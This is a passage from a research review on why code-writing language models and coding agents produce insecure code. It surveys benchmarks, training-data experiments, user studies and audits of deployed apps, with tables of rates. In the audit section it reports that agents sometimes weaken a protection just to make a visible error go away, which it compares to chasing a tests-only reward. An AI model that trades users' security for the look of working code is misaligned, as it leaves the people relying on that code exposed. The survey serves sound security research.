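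So the study doesn't show that base models give insecure code a higher probability than secure code. Its observation about length still holds, and matters more than the paper suggests. A defence is usually extra code, and the program would also work without it, so something in the prompt or the model's training has to make the defence's first token likely enough for the model to write it where it belongs.

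### Code from models and code from Stack Overflow

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, compared 411 programs written by nine open-weight models with 117 answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site from which programmers have long copied code. The 31 tasks included storing passwords, checking login tokens and querying a database. The prompts were ordinary requests that did not ask for security.

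Simple text searches looked for secure and insecure patterns in each sample. The security score is the share of the task's secure patterns that are present minus the share of its insecure ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. The models averaged 0.40 and the human answers 0.12. Counts for individual patterns are more informative than the averages:

| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---:|---:|
| *Secure* | | |
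| Strong password hashing | 1 of 6 | 41 of 41 |
| Parameterised database query | 4 of 8 | 35 of 40 |
| Login token's signature verified | 13 of 20 | 41 of 43 |
| User's text escaped in a web page | 0 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| *Insecure* | | |
| User's input passed to the system shell | 1 of 7 | 5 of 12 |
| Secret written into the login code | 0 of 20 | 29 of 80 |
| Any website allowed to call the API | 6 of 24 | 13 of 41 |

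Some of these differences are much better supported than others. The shell result is 42% against 14%, but the samples are so small that, if the true rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 24% of the time. The difference in hardcoded secrets, 36% against 0%, is very unlikely to be chance. For the last row, Rashidi's text reports that the human answers were worse, but the tables give 25% for humans and 32% for models. The models did better than the humans in Python (2 of 15, against 4 of 8) and worse in Go and JavaScript (11 of 26, against 2 of 16).

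Length affects both columns of this comparison too. The models' programs averaged 50 lines and the human answers 14, and a longer program gives a text search more chances to find any pattern, good or bad. A short fragment that shows how to call one function often has nowhere to put a hardcoded secret. The searches also detect only whether a pattern is present, and a program can call a strong hashing function and then use the result badly.

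The human sample is also a weak benchmark because highly voted answers are often old, and Rashidi treats their age as a likely cause of the gap. One of the printed answers is in Python 2, which lost official support in 2020. Many answers also respond to a narrower question than the one the models received.

### Why the average of the data is not the whole explanation

Models do not always reproduce the weaknesses of human code, although the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* places the root of insecure output in the pretraining data. If models copied the average programmer, and Stack Overflow were representative, they would use strong password hashing about one time in six, but in one study they used it every time. In another study, described in *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of 114 papers, generated code handled unexpected input at least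 as well as the human reference code in 94.2% of the cases that people rated.

Both results are consistent with the claim that models reproduce frequencies, because Stack Overflow is a small part of the training text, which also contains documentation and recent code. Most of the models people use have also gone through post-training. Rashidi suggests that the models have learned newer advice than the old answers contain. Under the mixture formula, a request to hash passwords also makes text about password hashing more relevant, and much of that text recommends a strong function. The results do rule out the cruder claim that a model's code for each task is about as secure as the public answers to it.

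Rashidi concludes that models do well when the safe choice is a well-known library call, but lose their lead when it requires anticipating a threat that nobody mentioned. This fits the remaining result of the log-probability study. A safe library call usually replaces an unsafe one and takes about as many tokens, so it becomes the default completion if it is the more common of the two. A check on an address or a file name is extra code that the program works without.

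Library design probably affects how often models write secure code. Code that verifies login tokens should state which signing algorithms it accepts, because an attacker may otherwise be able to choose a weak one. The models did this in 15 of 17 Python programs but in only 1 of 14 JavaScript programs. A likely reason is that the usual Python library, PyJWT, requires the programmer to list the algorithms when verifying a token, whereas the most common JavaScript library makes the list optional.

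One task was the running example, fetching a URL that the user provides. The models averaged −0.21 on it, and only 4 of 12 programs restricted the host. There were just two human answers, too few for a comparison. In one program, Tencent's Hy3 model wrote a comment that production code should validate URLs to prevent SSRF, then fetched the URL without validating it and followed redirects. Another model let any website call its API, under a comment advising programmers to restrict this in production, and a third hardcoded a placeholder key beside a comment recommending environment variables.

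In these cases the model named the threat in a comment, so the omission doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. Such comments are common in tutorials, where the author wants a short example that runs and leaves the rest to the reader. A model that gives tutorials a large weight would produce both the warning and the unprotected code. The programs that handled secrets also suggest that lack of knowledge isn't the cause. When the task was to load a secret key, all 12 programs read it from the environment or a secret store, but when the task was a login flow, 29 of 80 programs contained a hardcoded secret.

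The distinction between replacing and adding code has exceptions. Passing a command's arguments as a list is about as short and well known as passing a string to the shell, but the models often used the shell. The task's wording, "a shell command", may have favoured the unsafe form.

Rashidi also gave the models 21 short vulnerable programs to fix, and 77% of the 131 attempts succeeded. In 16% of attempts, the model removed the dangerous pattern without replacing it with a defence. The models fixed SQL injection, where a safe query replaces an unsafe one, in 27 of 28 attempts. They fixed path traversal in Python, where the code needs a new check on the file name, in only 2 of 7 attempts, and open redirects in none of 3. But they fixed SSRF in 4 of 5 attempts, and outside Python they correctly replaced an outdated password hash in only 7 of 14. These small samples therefore suggest only a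 tendency for models to replace unsafe code more reliably than they add missing checks.

The nine models don't include the best-known commercial assistants. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for the same three office scripts: a web scraper, an email sender and a program that sorts files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviewed the nine scripts. It found 17 kinds of flaw, nine of which appeared in code from all three assistants. Many of the flaws were failures to check URLs, file paths or email addresses.

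We would expect this overlap if the assistants share similar defaults, but the study is weak evidence of how serious the flaws are. The reviewer was told to list at most five problems per script and listed exactly five for all nine, which partly explains why the three assistants had similar totals. The study also had no human code for comparison. The missing URL check gives an outsider no new access when someone runs the scraper on their own computer and chooses the URL, but it becomes dangerous if the script later runs behind a web form.

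### Changing the training data

To show that training data caused a model's outputs, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same, not just compare outputs. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) did this with 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of open-source code. The static analyser Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions for some quality problem, including about 1% of all functions for a security problem.

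The team fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on the full set and another on a filtered set that left out the flagged functions and those with syntax errors. Both copies then generated code for the same 551,641 functions. The first produced at least one quality problem in 5.85% of them, and the second in 2.16%. The filtering did not noticeably reduce functional correctness. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, the two models solved 51% and 50%.

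Most of those problems had nothing to do with security. Semgrep reported about 5,030 security problems in the first model's code and 2,760 in the second's, a fall of 45%. All other problems fell by 71%. The flawed examples caused a good part of the insecure output, but more than half of it remained after they were removed. One likely source of the rest is pretraining, which covered 2 trillion tokens. Before any fine-tuning, the model already produced about 5,150 security problems on the same functions, slightly more than after fine-tuning on the full set.

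Because Semgrep both filtered the data and evaluated the output, the second model may have learned mainly to avoid what Semgrep flags. In one of Improta and colleagues' examples, the first model used the outdated MD5 function and the second used SHA-256, but the code computes an identifier for a vehicle listing, where MD5 may do no harm. More importantly, Semgrep can't filter out a function that lacks a security check unless one of its rules covers that check, so functions like the unchecked URL fetcher could remain in both datasets. The experiment is good evidence that models copy recognisably bad patterns, but weaker evidence about omissions.

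In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) tried the same approach on a much smaller scale. They trained one copy of an older model, CodeT5, on about 110,000 Python functions, and a second copy on the same set without the 6% that another analyser had flagged. On five test prompts, most of the code from both models was too broken to assess. On the one prompt that allowed a comparison, the model trained on the full set pasted a username straight into a database query, while the model trained on the filtered set used placeholders. The researchers call their evidence weak, and a single pair of programs can't support a strong conclusion.

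Improta and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues, who planted different amounts of vulnerable code in training sets of fewer than 700 functions. As the share of planted code increased, vulnerable output rose faster than that share. The experiment simulated a deliberate attack, so the sets were not much like real training data.

All of these experiments start from a pretrained model. *Bridging Generation and Training* finds ten papers that connect vulnerable training code with insecure output, through audits of training data, tests of finished models and planted examples. It also describes a controlled pretraining experiment that used the same architecture and number of tokens in each run, but that experiment removed code that doesn't compile and measured correctness. The claim that pretraining causes insecure defaults often rests on inference. For example,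 *Broken by Default* (2026) attributes flaws in memory allocation to patterns in the training data because instructions to write secure code left the flaws essentially unchanged, but the study did not vary the training data.

Vulnerable code gets into pretraining data. When a project repairs a flaw, old copies of the file remain in other repositories. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) proposes finding such copies in The Stack v2, the successor to the collection Improta and colleagues used, by checking whether developers later changed the file. An audit cited in the review found 19,944 files whose newer versions fix known vulnerabilities. This also complicates the log-probability study, because the models may have trained on many of the vulnerable files and their patches, and not equally often.

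### Programmers with and without an assistant

Whether using a model makes software less secure depends on what the programmer would have written without it, so we could not determine this from even a precise measure of the model's defaults. User studies address the question by giving a coding task to people with and without an assistant.

Studies of people programming with an AI assistant conflict on whether it makes their code less secure. Xia and Alalfi summarise a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues, in which participants with an assistant were more likely to submit insecure code and more confident in it. They cite another study in which people with an assistant wrote more secure code on complex tasks. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025) describes a study of student programmers, in which an assistant introduced some vulnerabilities but had only a small effect on security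 overall.

The choice of tasks could account for some of this disagreement. Someone who would have stored passwords with an outdated hash gains from an assistant that uses a strong one by default. A careful programmer who would have checked the address in a URL fetcher may end up with less secure code by accepting a version without the check, while someone who would have forgotten the check is no worse off. Skill with prompts matters too, since Perry and colleagues found that participants with better prompting strategies got better code. The assistants in that study are also several generations old, and the models Rashidi tested have their own defaults. The finding about confidence may hold for longer, because a missing check causes no error that would make a confident programmer look again.

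## How often working code is insecure when the prompt does not mention security

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete programs for 89 scenarios covering 18 types of weakness, and about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. According to *Broken by Default*, the researchers looked for known vulnerability patterns but did not prove that an attacker could exploit what they found. They also tested a version of Copilot that is now five years old, on tasks designed around likely mistakes.

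Many newer studies also test whether each program works, so they can measure the share of working programs that are insecure. This share matters most to someone who keeps any code that runs.

### Single functions

The most direct evidence comes from Santos de Moura and colleagues, whose prompts did not mention security. They used CWEval, a set of 119 tasks in five programming languages. Each task gives the model the first line of a function, a comment describing what the function should do, and the libraries it may use. Functional and security tests check the model's code. Each of 32 models wrote 100 programs per task.

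The researchers define the functionality–security gap as the share of all programs that work but fail the security test. Among the newest large models, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

The gap can stay about the same even when working code becomes more secure. It was about 31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it barely changed in two years. But only 69% of that model's programs worked, so about 44% of its working programs were insecure. A user who kept only working code was clearly better off with the newer model.

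An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues used the same tasks and concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer. In that study, the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude Sonnet but not for Llama, the only open-weight family tested. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested five other open-weight families, and the gap narrowed in all five, by 4 to 9 percentage points between the first and newest versions. They did not retest Llama, so its trend may have been flat, but it was not typical of open-weight models.

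Progress was uneven across types of weakness. Server-side request forgery, the flaw in the unchecked URL fetcher, became less common in every family. In log injection, a program writes a user's message to its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a line that looks like a genuine entry. This flaw stayed close to the maximum in almost every model. However, some types have only one or two tasks. Most of the models are also newer than CWEval, so they may have trained on it.

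### Whole web backends

A backend is the part of a web application that runs on the server and answers users' requests. *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) combines 28 backend designs, such as a forum or a shopping cart, with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. In each task, the model receives an exact description of each address the backend should offer and has to write the whole program.

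The researchers then ran each program and attacked it with exploits written by security experts. One design is a calculator that takes a sum as text. A short Python version can pass the text to `eval`, which runs any code it receives. One exploit sends a command instead of a sum, and another sends $10^{10^{10}}$ to exhaust the server. Other exploits check the database afterwards for badly stored passwords.

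A successful exploit proves that a backend is insecure, but a backend that resists every exploit may still have other flaws, so these results can only understate the problem. For the best of the 11 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, 61% of the backends worked and 37% both worked and resisted every exploit, so about 39% of the working ones were insecure. For o1, the figures were 62% and 31%, so half of its working backends were insecure, as were about half across all the models on average.

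These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Vero and colleagues also chose designs with potential vulnerabilities, since they would have learned little from a backend with nothing to attack.

### Features in existing projects

People increasingly ask a coding agent to add a feature to a project that already has thousands of files. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for this situation. "Vibe coding" means describing the software you want and accepting the agent's code with little review. SusVibes has 186 tasks from 100 Python projects, covering 79 types of security weakness.

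Each task starts from a real security fix. The researchers took the version of the project just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable, and had an agent delete the feature. A second agent, instructed not to mention security, wrote a request to put it back. A third checked whether the request justified every line of the repaired version. If it didn't, the process started again with a larger deletion.

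The tests came from the projects. As in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, both versions had to pass the functional tests, and only the repaired one could pass the security tests. Five software engineers then reviewed the security tests, because a test written for one fix can reject a different, equally safe solution. They rewrote many of them and left out 14 tasks.

SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, solved the most tasks when it ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code passed the functional tests in 57.0% of tasks (106) and both the functional and security tests in 11.8% (22), so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure. SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, at 12.9%.

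The feature requests did not mention security, but the general instructions in all the main runs told the agent to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The 79% therefore measures how often agents left out the specific defence after a general reminder, not what they do when nobody mentions security.

One task, taken from the website editing system Wagtail, was to write a function that turns a link in an article into HTML. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet copied the address into the page without checking it. An author could then save a link starting with `javascript:`, and its code would run in the browser of anyone who clicked it, including an administrator. The original fix allows only safe kinds of address. In another task, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro stored the maximum age of a login session but never compared it with the session's actual age, so a stolen session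 would never expire.

### How the choice of tasks affects the SusVibes result

For every task in SusVibes, a human programmer first wrote insecure code. The researchers kept only tasks where that code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so the original programmers would score 100% on the former and 0% on the latter. The 79% therefore measures how often an agent repeats a known human mistake. Like Guo and colleagues' results on Java bugs, it is weak evidence about ordinary requests. It also can't show that agents write less secure code than people.

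Two other features of the benchmark affect the rate. The security tests check only for the flaw that the project later fixed, so a solution can pass with a different vulnerability. The tasks are also unusually large, averaging 175 lines to write or change. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working and secure code on 15.4% of tasks where the original solution changed a single file, but on 3.0% (one task out of 33) where it changed more than two.

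### Newer agents on the same kind of task

The security company Endor Labs runs a 200-task version of SusVibes and publishes the scores of commercial agents. Its prompts also ask for security best practices. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which covers February to May 2026, with two September reports by Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is the share of working solutions that failed the security tests.

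| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

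Security improved a lot in a few months, but more than half of the best agents' working solutions still had the original flaw. Functional scores do not predict security well. Claude Opus 4.6 solved far more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4, but the two models' working solutions were insecure equally often.

The fixes are public, so a model may have memorised them. Endor removes solutions that the model seems to have memorised in training, or that an agent copied from the project's history or the web. Automatic checks flag suspicious cases, and a language model decides which to remove. When memorised solutions are included, Opus 5 produced secure working code in 46.4% of tasks and Fable 5.1 in 41.3%, but Fable 5.1 leads by five percentage points when they are removed.

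In some tasks, the request didn't state a security requirement, but an agent worked it out from the surrounding code. Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home, once let anyone on the network read its error log because it served the log as an ordinary file. Fable 5.1 read the code that serves such files, found that it skips the login check, and put the log behind a login.

Endor sells a security tool for coding agents, so it benefits when they score badly. It also revises its scores. Four days after publishing a score of 37.4% for Fable 5.1, it reported 36.9%.

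### Studies that do not test whether the code works

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives an average security pass rate of 56%, almost unchanged from 55% in the company's first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, and more than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%. Nearly all the code was syntactically correct, but code that a computer can parse may still not do what the user asked.

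The average hides very different results for the four types of flaw that Veracode lists:

| Type of flaw | Pass rate |
|---|---:|
| Weak cryptography | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

(In cross-site scripting, the flaw in the Wagtail example, an attacker's script runs in another user's browser.) The simple average of the four is 49%. With the same models and code, testing only the first two would give 85%, and testing only the last two would give about 14%.

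The published averages are also hard to reconcile. The overall average is 56%, but large models averaged 53%, and medium and small ones 51% each. An overall average can't be higher than the average of every group it covers, so the figures may cover different sets of models. Veracode sells code scanning, and its report recommends that companies check AI-written code more thoroughly.

*Broken by Default*, a paper by the two founders of Cobalt AI, reports a security flaw in 55.8% of 3,500 programs. Seven models each answered the same 500 prompts, and their rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The founders chose models that were cheap and easy to access, and left out the strongest ones. They found the flaws with their own analyser and do not describe any functional tests.

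The prompts cover five categories, with 100 prompts in each, so the overall rate is simply the average of the five:

| Category | Programs with a flaw |
|---|---:|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

The top two categories concern C and C++, languages in which the programmer manages memory directly. Without them, the average falls to 42%.

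For 1,055 programs (30% of the total), the analyser used Z3, a tool that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, to find an input that triggers the flaw, as well as matching patterns. For example, `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` is meant to reserve memory for $n$ integers of four bytes each. If $n$ is $2^{30}+1$, the program needs $2^{32}+4$ bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, this number wraps around to 4, so the program reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion.

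The proof is correct for that formula, but it places no limit on $n$. In a real program, an earlier line may limit $n$, or outsiders may be unable to set it. On a 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, and the same value causes no overflow. The founders ran seven selected examples and confirmed six, but those results are weak evidence about the other thousand or so.

### Why the rates differ so much

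| Study and model | What the model wrote | Programs counted | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One function | Working | 30% |
| Vero and colleagues, o3-mini | A whole backend | Working | 39% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | A feature in a large project | Working | 79% |
| Compagna, Fable 5.1 | A feature in a large project | Working | 57% |
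| Veracode, average | Not specified | All | 44% |
| *Broken by Default*, average | A short program | All | 56% |

How often working code is insecure depends at least as much on the tasks as on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol were both tested on CWEval and Endor's version of SusVibes. On CWEval, 28% of Gemini's programs worked but were insecure, compared with 58% on Endor's tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 13% and about 48%. The rates were higher on Endor's tasks even though Endor's prompts asked for secure code and CWEval's did not. The agent software around the models also differed, but the difficulty and selection of the tasks are the most obvious explanation.

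A longer program gives a model more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose each possible flaw appears in 20% of programs, independently of the others. Then 20% of programs will fail the security tests of a benchmark that checks for one flaw, and $1-0.8^3\approx49\%$ will fail those of a benchmark that checks for three. CWEval checks for one flaw per task, and BaxBench checks for an average of 3.3.

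The measured rate also depends on the detection method, as the earlier comparison of CodeQL with manual inspection showed. In a smaller experiment in *Broken by Default*, the founders' analyser flagged 65% of 250 programs, while two widely used analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6%. Most of the difference came from integer overflow, which neither Semgrep nor Bandit is designed to prove.

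Results for different models are comparable when the tasks and tests stay the same. On CWEval and Endor's tasks, newer models write more secure working code than older ones. Veracode's average has stayed flat, but it covers many models, including small ones, and the set of models may have changed between reports. Almost every model also still does badly in two of Veracode's four categories. CWEval shows the same lack of progress on log injection, so the studies agree more than their overall rates suggest.

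### Applications that people have put online

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines real applications rather than models' responses to benchmark prompts. The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by Claude Code and by Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description. From 74,800 projects, they kept 9,041 in which an AI agent had made the first commit (a saved set of changes) and written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications live on the internet, and the researchers chose 200 of them at random.

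AI agents audited each application four times and produced 11,150 reports. After removing the many duplicates and the reports that didn't hold up, two of the researchers checked the rest by hand and counted a flaw only if both agreed that it was exploitable. This left 1,186 flaws, two thirds of them critical or high in severity. At least one flaw appeared in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%.

The most common problem was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. It lets users see or change things they should not, usually because the server never checks who is making the request. Injection affected 54% and faulty authentication 52%.

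Deng and colleagues also classified how each flaw arose:

| How the flaw arose | Flaws | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The code broke a security rule that the request did not state | 658 | 55.5% |
| The design was suitable only for a demo | 174 | 14.7% |
| The agent added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 | 9.3% |
| A fix for a visible error weakened a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| The agent left a security step to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
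| Nobody finished temporary code | 50 | 4.2% |
| The agent relied on something that does not exist, such as a made-up function | 13 | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

More than half of the flaws therefore involve a requirement that the prompt did not state. Typical examples are code that stores passwords without hashing them and code that inserts untrusted text into a web page without escaping it.

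The flaws in demo designs and temporary code also fit the thesis. In one application, the login code looks up the user's email address and logs them in without asking for a password, below a comment that reads "TODO: Add password verification here". In another, the code for protecting secret tokens only encodes them in a different alphabet, with a comment that this is "for demo". These are the same kind of tutorial-style shortcuts that Rashidi found, but in applications that people had put online.

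But about a quarter of the flaws have little to do with typical code. Sometimes an agent adds a check to new pages but not to the old ones because it fails to keep track of a large project. An agent may also remove a protection to make an error message disappear, which achieves the goal the user can see. This resembles the effect of a reward that depends only on functional tests.

The researchers did not have the users' prompts, so they inferred what each request had contained from the code, its comments and the project's history. They acknowledge that they could identify insecure instructions only if someone had saved them in the project. The nine cases are therefore a minimum, and some of the 658 flaws may also come from unsaved instructions.

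The 91% figure also does not show that AI-built applications are worse than others, because the researchers did not audit a comparable set written by people. The rate depends on the size of the applications. They average 0.41 flaws per 1,000 lines, and at that density only about 2% of 50-line programs would contain a flaw. The sample covers only public code from two tools, so it may not represent private or commercial projects.

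### Repeating the original requests

For 70 of the flaws, Deng and colleagues also restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked a newer model, GPT-5.6-Terra, for the same feature. The prompt was short, like one from a user who isn't a programmer, and did not mention security. The same or a similar flaw returned in 54 of 210 runs, or 26%. For flaws that came from an unstated rule, the rate was 24%.

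The original agents made the mistake in all 70 cases because the researchers selected only cases in which they had. If an agent makes a particular mistake half the time, it will have made it in every case selected this way but will make it in only about half of the repeats. The newer model may also be better. Since the researchers did not rerun the original models, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to selection and how much to the newer model.

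SusVibes has the same problem, because each of its tasks also begins with a known mistake. The comparison with the repeated requests suggests that a single bad outcome is weak evidence of what an agent does by default. Across all the settings Deng and colleagues tried, 22% of the sets of three runs with the same model, prompt and project included both secure and insecure results.

### Why the rates do not identify the cause

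Models often write insecure code when the prompt doesn't mention security. We would expect this if insecure code is the default completion, but also if models couldn't write the secure version, if post-training had removed a secure habit, or if the benchmark contained mostly difficult cases. An overall rate can't distinguish these explanations.

Models' inability to write secure code explains some of the flaws, but probably not most. CWEval found that a model given 50 attempts at a task was more likely to write at least one program that was both working and secure. Preventing log injection takes a single step, removing the line breaks. In *Broken by Default*, models recognised the flaw in 70 of 89 of their own vulnerable programs when asked to review them. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper does not report how often the models also found flaws in safe code.

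Differences between similar tasks are better evidence for the thesis. In CWEval's Python tasks on reading YAML, a common format for settings, the prompt imports a loader that can run an attacker's code. About 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used that loader. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure. The models' knowledge of the risk probably doesn't differ that much between the two languages. As with the login-token libraries, the models seem to have used whatever the prompt or the library made easiest.

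Other results from the same study are harder to explain this way. A program that unpacks an archive should check that no file ends up outside the intended folder. Most of the Go programs included this check, although the prompt did not ask for it and the library did not provide it. Models can therefore add a defence without being asked. Perhaps Go programmers usually write this check, which would fit the thesis, but the study did not measure how common it is in public code. For log injection, the thesis predicts that programmers rarely remove line breaks, but none of these studies counted how often they do.

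## What changes when the prompt asks for secure code

Experiments that add security instructions to a prompt test the thesis. Asking for an address check should solve the problem if the model left it out only because the user didn't ask, but won't help if the model can't write one.

Adding "write secure code" to a prompt is an imperfect test, because the phrase still doesn't state the missing requirement. To produce a safe URL fetcher, a model has to identify that the endpoint allows SSRF, choose a defence that prevents it, and add that defence without breaking the feature. Some prompts leave all of this to the model, while others name the weakness or describe the defence.

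### General instructions

Two studies found that security instructions barely help. In *Broken by Default*, five models answered 50 prompts with and without instructions to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code. With the instructions, the share of programs with a flaw fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, a difference of ten programs out of 250.

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller effect for cryptographic code in Python. It used three versions of each of 150 tasks, such as encrypting and storing a message. The neutral version asked for production-ready code and gave no security advice. The secure version listed requirements for the task and ruled out known mistakes. The insecure version contained bad advice that a real user might give, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. Across seven models,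 76.9% of programs had a flaw after the insecure prompts, 74.2% after the neutral ones and 71.7% after the secure ones.

Other tests found much larger effects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* describes Backslash Security's comparison of seven older models. Adding "make sure you are writing secure code" to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share of secure outputs from 10% to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 60% to 100%.

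*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 142 short tasks in each of three languages. Six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote safe code 21.8% of the time without a security request and 84.3% of the time with one. For four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the figures were 17.8% and 33.9%.

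| Study and models | Added to the prompt | Insecure without it | Insecure with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Manolov and colleagues, seven models | Requirements for the task | 74% | 72% |
| *Broken by Default*, five models | Best practices, overflow guards | 65% | 61% |
| Infosecurity Magazine, GPT-4o | One general sentence | 90% | 80% |
| Infosecurity Magazine, GPT-4o | One sentence naming OWASP | 90% | 35% |
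| Infosecurity Magazine, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One general sentence | 40% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues, six commercial models | A general request | 78% | 16% |
| Xu and colleagues, four small models | A general request | 82% | 66% |

A coding agent's results fall between these extremes. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 built six web applications from neutral specifications, then rebuilt them from the same specifications plus a section of general requirements based on OWASP's list of the ten main web risks. The number of flaws fell from 51 to 24. All six applications used the same untuned section, so a better one might have prevented more flaws.

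### Wording, model and type of flaw

Wording explains part of the disagreement. With the general sentence, only 20% of GPT-4o's outputs were secure, compared with 65% when the sentence asked for OWASP's best practices. Neither sentence names a flaw, but in the mixture formula the second gives more weight to text by people who follow OWASP's advice. Similarly, the word "secure" in a request for a database server led some agents to generate the password properly. Deng and colleagues also found that asking for production-ready code was one of the most effective ways to reduce flaws in web applications.

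The choice of model matters at least as much. The same general sentence improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result by 40 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 10. Xu and colleagues also ran CWEval and counted a task as solved if at least one of ten programs passed both the functional and security tests. A general request raised the share of solved tasks from 71% to 87% for Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at 30% for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

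The effect also depends on the type of flaw. *Broken by Default* found that the instructions helped a little with authentication and cryptography but hardly at all with memory allocation, although they mentioned integer overflow. Many of the C++ tasks used by Xu and colleagues involve memory errors, yet a general request raised the commercial models' average in C++ from 8% safe to 90%. The models are about two years newer, which may explain most of the difference. The repairs also differ, because replacing an unsafe copying function with a safer one doesn't require extra code, as an overflow guard does.

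CIPHER's result depends on how the study counts flaws. Its secure prompts stated specific requirements and still achieved little, which looks like the strongest evidence against the thesis. But a judge model checked each program for 58 types of flaw, and a single finding made the program count as vulnerable. Suppose 20% of programs have the flaw that the prompt warns about and, independently, 70% have some other flaw. The share with any flaw is then $1-0.8\times0.3=76\%$. Even if the warning works every time, the share falls only to 70%.

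Manolov and colleagues report that the secure prompts often removed the flaw they targeted, but the code kept other weaknesses that the prompts didn't mention. Some of the 58 types of weakness are very hard to avoid in Python. One covers passwords that stay in memory in a form the program can't overwrite, which is true of any password stored in an ordinary Python string. CIPHER shows that stating one security requirement does little for the others, as we would expect if models use defaults for whatever the prompt leaves out.

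### Naming the likely weakness first

A user who doesn't know about SSRF can't ask for protection against it. Xu and colleagues built a system called BRACE that works out the relevant risks before any code exists:

1. A language model, the selector, reads the coding task and lists a few CWE weaknesses that could arise in it. It doesn't see any code or the benchmark's answer.
2. Ordinary software removes duplicates and any numbers that aren't in the CWE catalogue.
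3. For each remaining weakness, the software looks up the official name, description and recommended defences.
4. It appends these to the user's request, and a second model writes the code.

For the URL fetcher, a good selector would return CWE-918, and the prompt for the model writing the code would then include the standard advice on SSRF. The method needs no training and no access to the model's parameters.

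The small models' results show which part of the added text produces the effect. Each figure is an average over four models and three languages.

| What the model received besides the task | Safe programs |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 18% |
| A general request for secure code | 34% |
| Randomly chosen weaknesses, with descriptions and defences | 44% |
| Its own review of its first draft | 55% |
| Only the numbers and names of likely weaknesses | 88% |
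| Likely weaknesses, with descriptions and defences (BRACE) | 91% |

The 88% is the most informative figure because a name such as "SQL injection" contains no instructions for preventing it, so the models must already have known how. Full descriptions of random weaknesses helped far less, which rules out the possibility that any security text would have worked as well. Results were best when the prompt included three to five weaknesses per task, and with 100 the share of safe C++ programs fell below 40%.

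These percentages probably overstate the benefit for ordinary requests. Some of the tasks ask for unsafe code, for example by telling the model to copy a long string into a short buffer with `strcpy`, so the 18% partly reflects models following instructions. Nobody checked whether the programs did what the task required, and in the `strcpy` example the "safe" answer shortened the string the task specified. A small fine-tuned model judged safety, and it agreed with human annotators on 84% of 142 generated Python programs. That is accurate enough to support a 50-point difference but not a 3-point one.

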